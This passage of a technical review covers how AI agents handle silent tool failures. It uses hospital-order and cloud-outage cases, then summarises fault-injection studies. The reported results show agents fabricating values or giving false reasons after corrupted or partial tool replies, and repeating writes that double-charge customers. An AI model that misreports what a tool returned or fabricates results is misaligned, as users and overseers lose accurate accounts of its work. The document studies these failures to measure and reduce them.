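By June 2021, the queue had received 8,531 radiology orders and 2,512 orders for other services. The first clue came four days after the launch, when patients asked about scans that nobody had scheduled and a radiology technician reported the missing orders. Until March 2022, VA staff couldn't list the queue's contents themselves and relied on an Oracle Cerner employee to send them a list.

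VA reviewers carried out 1,286 assessments and found 149 cases of harm, of which they classed 2 as major, 52 as moderate and 95 as minor. In one of the major cases, a psychiatrist ordered a follow-up appointment in four weeks for a homeless patient who had recently screened positive for suicide risk. The order went to the unknown queue. Six weeks after the first appointment, the patient called a crisis line with a plan to kill himself, and was later admitted to hospital.

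The problem continued even after people knew about the queue. Oracle Cerner removed unmatched locations from the menu in September 2021 and added a warning in February 2022. In June 2022, the official in charge of the programme told the inspectors that the work was complete and that the queue held 28 orders on average, but the inspectors had found 522 in it that morning.

The VA's deputy secretary accepted the report's recommendations but disputed much of its account, blaming the unfulfilled orders mainly on human error, such as data-entry mistakes. The deputy secretary also objected to counting the radiology orders, which made up 77% of the total, saying they had not gone unfilled. The inspectors replied that staff had to deal with each of those orders too, and that the VA's previous system warned doctors about an invalid order and refused to accept it. The inspectors did not independently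 verify the VA's data on harm, but the main facts about the design are not in doubt, since both the VA and Oracle Cerner maintained that the queue was a function of the system and not a coding error.

The unknown queue was a dead-letter queue with no alarm, and at first nobody read it. Removing it might have made things worse, because orders that match no location have to go somewhere, and local VA leaders opposed removing it. The more basic fault was that the system offered doctors an invalid option, accepted it and returned a success message. Even a more capable agent would have no more reason than the doctors had to suspect a failure if its tool behaved the same way.

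### Failing fast or degrading gracefully

A component that detects a problem can fail fast, by stopping and returning an error, or degrade gracefully, by continuing with a reduced service. In "Avoiding fallback in distributed systems", Gabrielson argues against one form of graceful degradation called fallback, in which a system switches to a different method when its normal one fails. Amazon almost never uses fallback.

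In about 2001, a fallback turned a cache failure into an outage of Amazon's whole website. The site had started to show shipping speeds for its products, using a cache, a store of recent answers, to reduce the load on the main database. If the cache failed, the website queried the database directly. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at about the same time and the web servers' queries overwhelmed the database. The website went down, and so did the warehouses, which used the same database. Without the fallback, customers would only have been unable to see shipping speeds.

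Gabrielson argues that fallback code is hard to test and runs so rarely that its bugs can stay hidden for years. Amazon prefers to return an error and let the caller decide whether to retry. When a second method is essential, Amazon's engineers use it regularly so that they know it works.

Failing fast has problems too. It works only if a component can detect that it is failing, but the networking blog post *Worth Reading* (2021) observes that cloud services often become unbearably slow while still responding to health checks. Software can also fail fast when it doesn't need to. In 8% of the catastrophic failures that Yuan and colleagues studied, the software shut down the entire system because of an error it could have survived.

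After an outage in November 2025, the internet company Cloudflare adopted a rule that its systems should use the last configuration that worked, which it calls "fail stale". Where that isn't possible, its engineers have decided for each failure whether the system should continue with reduced functions or stop.

The outage allows a direct comparison of the two approaches because the same faulty file reached two versions of Cloudflare's software. According to ilert's *Postmortem Library*, the newer version returned server errors, while the older one kept working but gave visitors a bot score of zero. Websites that used the scores to block bots therefore treated real people as bots. The errors caused a worse outage, but anyone could see them, while the zeros looked like ordinary data.

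A degraded answer is much safer if it comes with a label. An agent that gets yesterday's account balance, marked with yesterday's date, can pass on both. Without the date, it will probably present the balance as current. Charges and emails, however, have no degraded version. If a tool responds to a timeout by switching to a second payment provider, the customer may pay both.

Agents also invent fallbacks that no engineer planned. If a search tool fails, an agent may try another website or answer from memory. Gabrielson's objection applies even more strongly to these fallbacks, because a team can at least practise one it wrote itself.

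### Applying this experience to agents

Queues, load balancers and databases behave the same way whether the caller is an agent or an ordinary program. A broker will redeliver an agent's message if it isn't acknowledged, and a publisher confirm will show only that the message reached the broker. Operating experience with them is therefore good evidence about the infrastructure agents depend on, and it shows that these faults occur in mature systems run by professionals.

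Engineering practice provides weak evidence about how often agents fail silently. The documentation from AWS and RabbitMQ explains what their products should do, but not how often messages go missing. Failure reports leave out failures that nobody noticed, and the VA's lost orders might have stayed lost for longer if patients hadn't asked about their scans.

We can't predict from engineering practice what an agent will do with a signal. Developers can write a consumer that responds to a redelivery flag the same way every time. If the harness instead passes the flag to a language model in a tool result, the model may check for an earlier charge or ignore the flag, and its response may vary from one run to the next.

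Alarms may also need to fire sooner. A monitor that waits five minutes before reporting a silent server works well when engineers respond to the alarm, but in that time an agent that received a false "ok" could take many further steps based on it.

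## Experiments: tools that return wrong or incomplete data

An agent's response to bad data depends on the model, so researchers have to test it. They use fault injection, which means deliberately causing a specific failure. In a typical experiment, software between the agent and its tools replaces a tool's reply with an error, a wrong value or only part of the data. The researchers know the true value, so they can check the agent's answer against it.

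### A broken calculator

In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave five language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 300 arithmetic problems such as 9 × (20 + 7), each with a calculator's output. To simulate a broken calculator, they replaced a digit, added or removed digits, or flipped the sign.

The models tended to copy the wrong result and invent a justification for it. Their accuracy fell by up to 47% from their best results without a tool. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-3.5 got 23% of the problems right and GPT-4 got 76%.

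The models did better when they only had to accept or reject the calculator's output. GPT-3.5 judged 79% of outputs correctly and GPT-4 92%, where guessing would score 50%. So a model can often recognise a bad result when asked about it, yet still rely on one while solving a problem. An agent can make the same mistake in the middle of a task, because nobody asks it about each result.

Models most often caught errors that changed many characters. The size of the numerical error mattered much less, and models caught far fewer errors when the correct answer was above a million. One wrong digit in a large invoice total is therefore hard to catch, even if it changes the total by thousands of dollars.

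### How often agents notice

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) ran 1,920 trials with six models on 24 simulated tasks, such as booking travel and managing files. In most trials, the software injected one fault: a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter or a wrong value in an otherwise normal reply. To create a wrong value, it changed a number by 20 to 60%, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field. A separate language model then read the call, the result and what the agent wrote next, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. This model wasn't told which trials contained faults.

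Agents reported a problem in 91.3% of trials with explicit errors, 58.8% of trials with wrong values, and 26.8% of trials where the call had worked normally. A wrong value therefore raised the rate by only 32 percentage points over a normal call. The estimate for wrong values is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 46% to 71%, because the study used so few tasks.

The three explicit faults call for different responses, since an agent can retry after a timeout but has to find another route if a tool is missing. But agents noticed all three at almost the same rate, between 91.2% and 91.6%. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error message and pay much less attention to a reply's content.

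Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, found a similar gap in ten more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Their agents took over e-commerce tasks partway through, with a log of the earlier tool calls. The researchers made three versions of each log that differed only in one value, which was correct, plausible but wrong, or replaced by an explicit failure. In a wrong version, for example, a tool that should return "local sports" as a user's main interest might return "blockchain" because one of the user's football videos mentioned it.

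| Value in the log | Agents that noticed a problem | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | – | 72–83% |
| Explicit failure | 47–59% | 51–56% |
| Plausible but wrong | 21–34% | 28–40% |

The ranges cover the ten models. Zhang and colleagues count an agent as noticing a problem only if it also acts on it, which partly explains why their rates are lower than Kraishan's. Agents may also be less likely to catch a wrong value in a log than one they have just received. But the scoring rule and the use of logs applied to both kinds of fault in the study, so neither explains why agents missed wrong values more often than the other kind of fault.

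Agents noticed 34% of numbers that the researchers had moved into a neighbouring range, but only 10% of categories that were too broad or too narrow. According to a language model used as a judge, 146 of the 167 wrong values would change the business result, for example by leading to a different product recommendation.

In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) altered the tools' interfaces, the user's request, the tools' output or the environment the tools ran in, and tested seven models on 15,456 cases. Altered output hurt the models' performance most.

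### What agents tell the user

Sethi and colleagues studied what an agent tells the user after a tool has failed. The garbled bank balance described earlier comes from their experiment, in which the tool returned this reply:

`{"status":"ok","data":{"value":#Zx!!}}`

They gave each answer one of four labels:

| Label | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Honest report | Withholds the value and gives the real reason | "The account service returned an unreadable value" |
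| Unfaithful refusal | Withholds the value and gives a false reason | "I am not able to access account balances" |
| Hedged | Gives a value with a warning | "The balance appears to be #Zx!!, though this may be corrupted" |
| Fabrication | Gives a value without a warning | "The current balance is $4,182.30" |

The study counted unfaithful refusals and fabrications as dishonest. The main experiment used one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 688 questions. The tool returned the same unusable reply every time the agent called it, so the only good answer was to report the problem honestly. The deployment prompt, written like a company's instructions to its agent, told the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned.

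Under this prompt, 14.1% of answers were dishonest, but the rate varied widely with the reply:

| Tool's reply | Status | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|---|
| Value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | ok | 45.3% |
| Corrupted value | ok | 23.3% |
| Outdated or unavailable value | ok | 18.6% |
| Required field missing | ok | 14.0% |
| No data | ok | 8.1% |
| Reply cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| Server error | error | 0.0% |
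| Timeout | error | 0.0% |

None of the 172 answers that followed an "error" status was dishonest. Sethi and colleagues attribute almost all of the variation to whether the reply signals the failure. That probably overstates the effect of the status, because the replies also differ in content. A redacted reply has a placeholder where the answer should be, and the model can repeat it, while an error reply has nothing to repeat. The "no data" reply also has no value, so comparing it with the error reply is fairer, and the difference between those two is 8 points. An experiment would have to send the same content under both statuses to separate the two effects completely.

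Only one of 5,111 answers was hedged, so readers of an agent's report can't rely on it for a warning when a value is doubtful.

Sethi and colleagues read the standard prompts of nine software frameworks for building agents and found that none included instructions for what the model should do when a tool fails. They tested three of the prompts, and the rate of dishonest answers was highest with CrewAI's, at 24.7%.

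### Silent ingestion

When a tool returns only part of the data, an agent can get the wrong answer without inventing anything. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* reports a run in which an agent had to add up revenue from a file, but the tool returned only half of the rows. The agent added those up correctly and reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00". The true total was $48,750.

The researchers gave four agents 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, and injected nine types of fault. They graded each final answer as correct, as an honest failure or as a fabrication, which here means any answer that asserts a wrong or unsupported value. The revenue total counts as a fabrication under this definition, even though it came from real data. The results for the 2,100 runs with faults were:

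| Model | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often. An evaluation that measured only correct answers would rate the two about equally.

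Partial data caused the most fabrication, at 38.3% of runs, compared with 15.3% when the system denied permission and 6.1% when a database was locked. DeepSeek-V4 still fabricated in 27.2% of its partial-data runs. The true effect of missing data is probably larger, because in 84 of the 307 runs with this fault, the reply contained nothing the software could remove.

The 38.3% is much higher than the 3.5% that Sethi and colleagues found for replies that were cut off. In their experiment, the cut removed the requested value, so the model could see that it was missing. When a file is missing half its rows, however, the agent can still calculate a total, and the total looks normal.

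*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* calls this mechanism silent ingestion, in which the agent accepts faulty data on first contact, without retrying or flagging a problem, and bases its answer on it. Fabrication was less common in runs with more retries, falling from 20.7% of runs with at most one retry to 7.0% of runs with three or more. This is evidence against the other explanation the paper considers, that agents usually fabricate because repeated retries leave them short of steps.

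The retry figures don't show that retrying makes an agent more honest, because they count only retries of calls that visibly failed. A partial reply looks like a success, so the faults that cause the most fabrication mostly end up in the low-retry group whatever the agent does. When access was denied outright, fabrication stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried. The figures are still evidence against the idea that repeated retries cause most fabrication.

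The researchers also counted how often agents repeated a call that had returned partial or malformed data. The agent repeated the call at most once in 91% of these runs, and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication. The agent repeated the call more than once in only 55 runs, too few to show whether repeating helps.

The best evidence for silent ingestion comes from a further experiment that kept the task and the timing of the fault the same and changed only the content of the reply. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data, 19.8% with a valid but empty result and 16.0% with an explicit denial. For DeepSeek-V4, the rate was 25% with partial data and zero with a denial. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 37% and 33%, so a clear denial doesn't protect against fabrication in every model.

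### From noticing to recovery

An agent that notices a bad value still has to find the right one and use it. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on the ToolMaze benchmark, in which tools return either explicit errors or normal-looking replies with flawed content, such as a negative number of items in stock. Either kind of failure can be temporary, so that calling the tool again fixes it, or permanent.

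Even when the prompt warned them about tool failures, agents recovered from 81% of temporary explicit errors but only about 28% of temporary silent ones. A single retry would have fixed either kind. Without the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks with no tool failure, 49% with a temporary explicit error, and just under 6% with a temporary silent one.

In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, an agent could also get the correct value by calling the original tool again. Agents that noticed the wrong value completed 65.5% of tasks when they called the tool again and 38.7% when they didn't. The agents chose whether to call it again, so some of this difference may reflect easier tasks or better models. In one run that failed even though the agent called the tool again, the agent worked out the correct timestamps for a video's comments, then changed its definition of the opening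 period and picked the wrong comment.

Kraishan measured recovery by checking whether a run with a fault left the simulated environment in the same final state as a fault-free run of the same model. Because agents vary from run to run, even two fault-free runs matched in only 63.3% of cases. Runs with a wrong value matched in 60.4%, so that fault had no clear effect. A missing tool reduced the figure to 39.9%.

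Wrong values may have done more harm than this measure can detect. The software changed only what the agent read, not the underlying data. An agent that repeated a false account balance to the user would still count as having recovered, because the account itself was unchanged. Tests that check only the final state of a database can therefore miss false reports.

Noticing a fault had no clear link with recovery in Kraishan's trials. Agents recovered in 55.6% of the runs where they treated the result as a problem and 55.7% of the runs where they didn't. Among runs with the same type of fault, noticing was positively linked with recovery, but the link weakened and was no longer statistically significant after also accounting for the model.

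### When the tool is right and looks wrong

An agent that distrusted every surprising result would also make mistakes. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models on 750 questions that required a tool, in fields such as finance, medicine and law. Each tool returned a value that differed from one the model might remember, such as a different price for a well-known share. The correct response was to use the tool's value.

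After calling the tool, most models ignored its result in less than 6% of questions. The exceptions were two Llama 3.1 models, the larger of which ignored it in 11% of questions and the smaller in 30%. Models more often failed to call the tool at all, and even the best models did this in about 12% of questions.

An agent should accept a surprising value in Soni's benchmark but not in the fault-injection studies. Training a model to trust its tools more could therefore improve its score on the benchmark and make silent ingestion worse. To do well on both, an agent needs a reason to doubt a particular value, such as a contradiction with something else it has read.

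### Does more reasoning help?

Two of the studies seem to conflict on whether reasoning helps. Kraishan paired three reasoning models, which deliberate before they answer, with standard models from the same families. The reasoning models treated faulty results as a problem 9.3 points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and recovery was about the same. But in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, removing step-by-step reasoning from the agents raised fabrication from 17.3% to 25.6%, and from 38% to 52% with partial data.

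Kraishan prompted every agent to work step by step, so even the standard models could reason in their ordinary text. Those trials therefore compared some reasoning with more reasoning, while the other study compared some reasoning with none. Both results could be right if a little reasoning helps an agent catch bad data and more adds nothing.

The two studies also measured different things. Kraishan judged noticing by what the agent wrote, so an agent that spotted a problem and changed course without mentioning it counted as not noticing. Reasoning models may do this more often because they can work through a problem before writing to the user. That would explain why they changed their actions more often while apparently noticing less, but the study can't confirm it. The fabrication study graded the final answer, regardless of whether the agent mentioned the problem.

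The evidence against reasoning models is also fairly weak. It comes from three pairs of models, and the Qwen pair shows by far the largest difference, at 16.6 points. Claude's difference was 6.2 points and lost statistical significance in an alternative analysis. DeepSeek's difference wasn't significant, and its reasoning model sometimes wrote tool calls as ordinary text, so they never ran.

Sun and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning had mixed effects. It doubled GPT-3.5's accuracy with the broken calculator, from 23% to 46%, but reduced its accuracy from 79% to 70% when the model only had to accept or reject the output. Across the models, most mistakes made with reasoning in this second task were rejections of correct results, often because the model had miscopied the equation.

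The evidence supports letting an agent reason before it uses a tool's result, but it doesn't justify assuming that the reasoning version of a model is safer. A better test would turn reasoning on and off in the same model and examine both its reasoning and its final answers.

### Older models and artificial faults

Many of the tested models are small or old. Llama-3.1-8B dates from 2024, and *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* used a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, to grade its answers. None of the studies tested the strongest models available in December 2026, which may well make fewer of these mistakes.

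Some evidence suggests that general progress won't remove the problem quickly. Among the six open-weight models that Zhu and colleagues tested, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 points in ordinary task success but only 4.9 points in recovery from faults, though six models are too few to establish a trend. In the e-commerce experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 detected only 34% of wrong values, the highest share of any model tested.

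The faults are artificial too. Researchers decide how often they occur and what they look like, so the percentages don't estimate how often agents fail in ordinary use. Researchers also decide whether a second call helps. In the experiments by Kraishan and Zhang and colleagues, the tool works normally when the agent calls it again. But the people-search service described earlier would return the same empty list for "vice_president" every time, so repeating the search would only seem to confirm the empty result.

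Some wrong values are also impossible to notice. If a tool reports a balance that is 30% too high and the agent has seen nothing to compare it with, even a perfect reasoner would accept it. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem in 1,191 runs with faults. An agent's choices determine which other records it reads, so the same agent facing the same fault may see contradictory evidence in one run and not in another. A benchmark can therefore record agents adopting a wrong value when few or none of them had seen evidence against it in time. *SSCBench* recommends reporting how many runs contained such evidence before treating adoption as a failure to respond to it.

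## Experiments: lost replies, late requests and dropped messages

When a reply goes missing, an agent has no data to examine, only a timeout, and it must decide whether to repeat an action that may already have happened. Testing how well agents make this decision requires a record of what each action did. According to Li, earlier fault-injection benchmarks such as *ReliabilityBench* (2026) don't track whether a failed write took effect, so they don't penalize an agent for charging a customer twice.

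### A sandbox with a hidden ledger

Li ran 25,930 tests in a sandbox of six simulated services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. In each test, an agent gets an ordinary office job, such as billing several customers for an invoice and telling finance. The longest job takes about ten writes (calls that change something). The agent can also wait, which moves a simulated clock forward, or ask an on-call operator, who checks what really happened and answers 15 simulated minutes later.

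The sandbox records every effect in a ledger that the agent can't see, and a program grades the run against that ledger. A run has exactly-once success if every required effect happened exactly once and the agent damaged no unrelated records. A second charge counts as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it.

Li used twelve faults. Five end in a timeout and follow the outcomes described earlier. These are a lost request, a lost reply, a half-completed batch, and two versions of late commit, in which the request takes effect either 90 seconds after the agent sent it or after a random delay of up to two hours. Two more faults end in a general server error, which the service returns without having acted in one case and after acting in the other. In redelivery, the network delivers the request twice and the agent sees an ordinary success. In the remaining four, the service refuses the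 request and gives a reason, for example that the agent has sent too many requests.

Li compared pairs of runs that differed only in whether the timed-out request had taken effect, to confirm that agents couldn't tell this from the reply alone. Agents took the same next step in 87% of pairs, about as often as in repeated runs of an identical case (82%).

### How often agents repeat an action

Li tested nine models available in September 2026. The duplicate rates below leave out GPT-4.1, which completed only 87% of its planned runs.

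| Fault | What the agent first sees | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost reply | Timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
| Misleading error | Server error, although the request took effect | 8% | 47% |
| Late commit (90 seconds) | Timeout | 56% | 70–71% |
| Redelivery | Success | 74% | 75% |

The frontier models did well after a lost reply because they usually read the state back before doing anything else. The same habit fails after a late commit because the agent reads the state before the request has taken effect. In 297 late-commit runs, the agent repeated the request within a minute of the timeout, and 69% of these runs produced a duplicate.

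Agents didn't avoid duplicates by waiting longer before repeating a request. All 123 runs in which the agent waited at least a minute produced a duplicate, and nearly all of them involved a service whose read-back lags. The agents waited for the documented lag to pass, but they counted it from the timeout. They should have counted it from when the request took effect, which they had no way of knowing.

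In another 84 runs, the agent never repeated the request, and in almost all of these the request was carried out exactly once. Never retrying would still be a poor general rule, because sometimes the service hasn't carried out the request at all. In those cases, agents completed 99% of tasks and caused duplicates in only 0.6%, so most of them checked and retried correctly.

Frontier models differed widely on late commits. GPT-6 Astra produced duplicates in 25% of these runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 68%. In one run, GPT-6 Astra got a timeout on a LinkedIn post, looked for the post and asked the operator instead of publishing again. With redelivery, the agent sees only a success, so it has no such decision to make. All eight models produced duplicates in 74% or 75% of redelivery runs. The other quarter presumably involved writes that accepted an idempotency key or did no harm when repeated.

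Agents didn't seem to take more care with irreversible actions. After an ambiguous fault, they repeated an irreversible write without checking in 9.6% of cases and a reversible one in 6.3%, though the difference is too uncertain to show that they took less care with irreversible writes.

As in the other fault-injection studies, these rates don't show how often such faults happen in ordinary use.

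### Model, tool contract or harness

Li wanted to know whether preventing duplicates depends mainly on the model, the tool contract or the harness. Li fitted a regression that predicted duplicates from the model, the contract and the type of fault, then used Shapley values to divide the regression's explanatory power among these three factors. A factor's Shapley value is the average explanatory power it adds across every order in which the factors could enter the regression.

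| Factor | Faults that an immediate read-back can resolve | Faults that it can't resolve |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 53% | 8% |
| Tool contract | 30% | 81% |
| Type of fault | 18% | 10% |

An immediate read-back can resolve a lost reply, a misleading error or a partial batch, so a model that checks carefully can avoid most of the duplicates these faults cause. A read-back can't resolve late commits or redelivery, where the outcome depends mostly on whether the tool accepts an idempotency key. Replacing a weak model with a frontier model would therefore prevent many of the duplicates caused by the first three faults, but few of those caused by late commits and redelivery.

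These shares depend on what Li chose to compare. In another experiment with only frontier models, the model's share for resolvable faults fell to 39% and the contract's rose to 42%, because the models were more alike. Li also split the faults into two groups only after planning the study. The original analysis combined all the faults and put the model's share at only 9%, which would have suggested that the choice of model hardly matters.

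To test the effect of the harness, Li compared three products, GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and OpenAI's Codex CLI, with a minimal harness. Their duplicate rates ranged from 26% to 30%, and the harness accounted for 3% of the explained variance on resolvable faults and none on the others. The number of tokens used, the small pieces of text that models process, varied much more. A Codex CLI run used about 153,000 tokens, while a run in the minimal harness used about 12,000.

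Harnesses can still matter. Li removed some of their usual differences by restricting them all to the sandbox's tools and giving them the same introductory instructions. A harness that automatically retries requests can do considerable damage.

### Retries that the model never sees

Many software libraries automatically resend a request after a timeout or server error. Li added this behaviour to the harness, with up to three retries and a growing pause between them. Average exactly-once success across four models fell from 72% to 50%. If the first request had taken effect and only the reply was lost, the harness resent the request before the model could check.

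The retries also removed most of the advantage of a better model. Without retries, GPT-6 Sol had exactly-once success in 79% of runs and Microsoft's MAI-Code-1.1-Flash in 59%. With retries, the rates fell to 51% and 48%.

By other measures, the retries looked like an improvement. The average run took 0.7 simulated minutes instead of 1.7 and needed 6.6 tool calls instead of 8.7, and agents still completed nearly every task. A firm that tracked only speed, tool calls and completed tasks would have kept the retries on while they doubled the charges to some customers.

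When the harness retried only after the service reported that it was temporarily unavailable or receiving too many requests, exactly-once success stayed about the same as without retries. In the sandbox, these two replies mean that the service hasn't carried out the request.

### When checking makes things worse

Among frontier models, the duplicate rate was 13% for writes with no read-back, 28% for writes with an up-to-date read-back, and 31% for writes with a lagging one. Li had expected writes to be safer when the agent could check them.

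The difference arose because agents with no way to check a write asked the operator in 87% of cases, while agents with a read-back nearly always used it and trusted the result. But the read-back couldn't show a request that was still in transit.

This finding comes from one service, a simulated version of the social network X, with an operator who always knows the truth. A real colleague might take hours to answer or might guess. Li also tested an operator who never answers, and the agents' duplicate rate was 26%, compared with 28% when the operator answered. That suggests agents didn't respond to silence by retrying, but the test covered all the services, so it is weak evidence about X in particular.

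An up-to-date read-back still helps when only the reply was lost. Among agents that checked before repeating a request, 0.8% caused a duplicate when the read-back was up to date, compared with 13.4% when it lagged.

Li also built a guard, software that sits between the agent and its tools. The guard attaches keys where the tool accepts them, checks for an earlier effect before letting an identical request through, and blocks repeats that it can't check. It reports unknown outcomes to the model. The guard raised exactly-once success from 59% to 76% for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, the weakest of the four models in this test, but made no difference to Claude Opus 5.5, which already checked its own work.

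The guard made GPT-6 Sol more likely to produce duplicates after a late commit. The model asked the operator in 3% of runs with the guard, down from 12% without it, and checked and retried in 88%, up from 59%. The guard's check couldn't detect pending requests either, so duplicates rose from 50% to 71%.

Li attributes this to the guard's note that it would check before any identical retry, which may have made asking a person seem unnecessary. The explanation is plausible but untested, because Li tried removing the note only for the two models that the guard helped most, where it made no difference. Li recommends attaching keys silently, or telling the model that the outcome is uncertain without promising to resolve it.

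### Waiting compared with idempotency keys

In Li's original services, only two of the eleven kinds of write that are unsafe to repeat accepted a key. Li made all eleven accept one and changed nothing else except the tool descriptions that mention the key. Agents attached a key in 98% of runs without prompting, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The rate fell from 61% to 9% after late commits and from 74% to 7% after redelivery.

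If a tool doesn't accept keys, the harness can wait instead. Li programmed the harness to hold back a repeated request until a set time after the original, plus any read lag, and then check for the effect. The table gives exactly-once success and average run length in simulated minutes, for late commits only.

| Approach | Success, 90-second delay | Minutes | Success, random delay | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
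| Agent decides alone | 39% | 2.9 | 34% | 2.8 |
| Wait 1 minute | 43% | 3.2 | 42% | 2.9 |
| Wait 2 minutes | 99% | 3.8 | – | – |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99% | 6.2 | 67% | 6.1 |
| Wait 15 minutes | – | – | 71% | 14.3 |
| Wait 1 hour | – | – | 84% | 49.9 |
| Keys on every write | 91% | 0.9 | 92% | 0.9 |
| Keys on every write, with the guard | 93% | 1.5 | 94% | 1.5 |

With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting two minutes worked better than keys did in practice. A firm whose payment service guarantees a short maximum delay could reasonably choose to wait. With random delays of up to two hours, even an hour's wait was less reliable than a key and made the average run more than 30 times as long. Li also tested a hypothetical harness that was given the exact time each pending request would take effect. It reached 99%, but its average run took 19.5 minutes, so knowing the timing doesn't remove the delay.

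Nobody has published a realistic distribution of delays for these services, so Li chose one, and the exact figures for random delays depend on that choice. If most delays were under five minutes, the results for waiting would be much better.

Keys fell short of 100% only because agents didn't always use them properly. In 432 runs, the agent repeated a late request with its original key, and none produced a duplicate. In 56 others, the first attempt had no key, and 68% of these runs produced a duplicate. In two more, the agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both produced a duplicate. A harness could prevent this last mistake by choosing one key for each intended action and replacing any other key the model supplies.

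Waiting also doesn't prevent duplicates from redelivery, because redelivery produces no error to prompt a wait. Across all the faults, the imaginary harness that could see pending requests had exactly-once success in only 87% of runs with the original services. Nearly all of its remaining duplicates came from redelivery on writes without keys. When every write had a key, attached by the guard, exactly-once success reached 99%.

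### Without the "exactly once" instruction

Every task in the main experiments ended with a sentence asking the agent to perform each action exactly once. Most people who ask an agent to send an invoice wouldn't think to add that, so Li removed the sentence and repeated some of the runs with six models.

The duplicate rate rose from 12% to 22% on faults that a read-back can resolve. On these faults, it rose from 29% to 51% for the weaker models and from 4% to 7% for the frontier models. After late commits, the overall rate rose from 58% to 71%. It hardly changed for redelivery, because the agent has no decision to make there. The frontier models' 0.5% rate after a lost reply is therefore somewhat too low for everyday instructions, and the weaker models' rates are much too low.

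When Li deleted every statement about how quickly new records become visible from the tool descriptions, duplicates rose from 22% to 34% on a matched set of runs. Explicitly warning agents that a write was unsafe to repeat didn't help, and the duplicate rate was 24%. General advice in the prompt, including a reminder that a timeout doesn't mean an action failed, raised exactly-once success from 59% to 67% for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash but did almost nothing for Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Sol.

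### Other experiments on uncertain actions

Shengyao Sun's *Did It Happen?* (2026) introduced the paired design that Li adopted, in which the agent sees the same timeout whether or not the action took effect. As Li describes it, Sun tested five models on 81 types of software engineering task. When the models had neither a stable key nor a way to query the action's status, they retried without checking about half the time.

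Li's frontier models did far better than this after a lost reply. Sun's basic condition gave agents no status query, while nearly all of Li's tools came with a read-back, and Li told agents to perform each action exactly once. The models differed too. In both studies, agents did much better when the tool gave them a way to check whether an action had gone through, but Sun left out lagging read-backs and partly completed actions, which caused some of the duplicates in Li's sandbox.

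In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) tested a wrapper that checks whether an action has already taken effect before retrying it. They used one model, Gemini Flash-Lite, and two tasks: activating a customer's account, which includes sending one welcome message, and recording an invoice. They ran each combination of task, method and fault level 25 times. At the highest fault level, the wrapper reduced the share of runs with duplicates from 72% to 20% on the customer task and from 76% to 20% on the invoice task.

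The comparison overstates the wrapper's benefit, because the agents without it were prompted to retry failed calls without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. Few developers would give an agent those instructions. When Li rebuilt the wrapper and compared it with agents free to decide for themselves, it raised exactly-once success from 59% to 62% for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash and didn't improve it for the stronger models.

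Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues also tested a version that checks but never retries, and reports a failure if it can't confirm the action. In this separate test on the customer task, the check-only version completed about 80% of tasks, with duplicates in 20% of runs. The full wrapper completed 72%, with duplicates in 28%, and the agents that retried blindly completed 58%, with duplicates in 42%. The gap between the two checking versions is small for an experiment of this kind, but it suggests that most of the benefit came from checking, and that each retry gives the system another chance to fail.

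Preventing a duplicate does not show whether the original action happened. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested these two problems separately by crashing an agent's harness at chosen moments. The full harness keeps a durable record of each intended action, sends the action with a key, and after a crash queries the target service to check whether the effect exists, a step Xu calls reconciliation. In 200 tests with crashes or repeated requests, the full harness caused no duplicates, while each of three simpler designs caused 117.

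Xu then switched off reconciliation and kept the keys. In 100 tests where the harness crashed just after the action took effect, the action was still never duplicated, but the harness could never determine the outcome. In the case of the $40 charge, the customer wouldn't be charged twice, but the finance manager still wouldn't know whether the invoice had been paid.

Xu's full harness had only about a seventh of the simplest design's throughput. It also did not mark an action as complete without saved evidence, so when Xu made the evidence fail to save, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. The tests replayed model responses that Xu had recorded, so they measure how the harness handles a crash, not what a model would decide after one.

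A tool may also hang without returning a result or an error. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, found 1,217 of these silent drops among 14,829 failures reported in public projects that use the Model Context Protocol. They injected a similar mix of faults into 25 tasks, and the agents' average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. A model with 120 billion parameters completed fewer runs under these faults (91%) than one with 20 billion (96%). But delays and silent drops made up only about a tenth of the injected mix, so the overall scores mostly reflect explicit errors and don't show the effect of a missing reply by itself.

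### Dropping messages between agents

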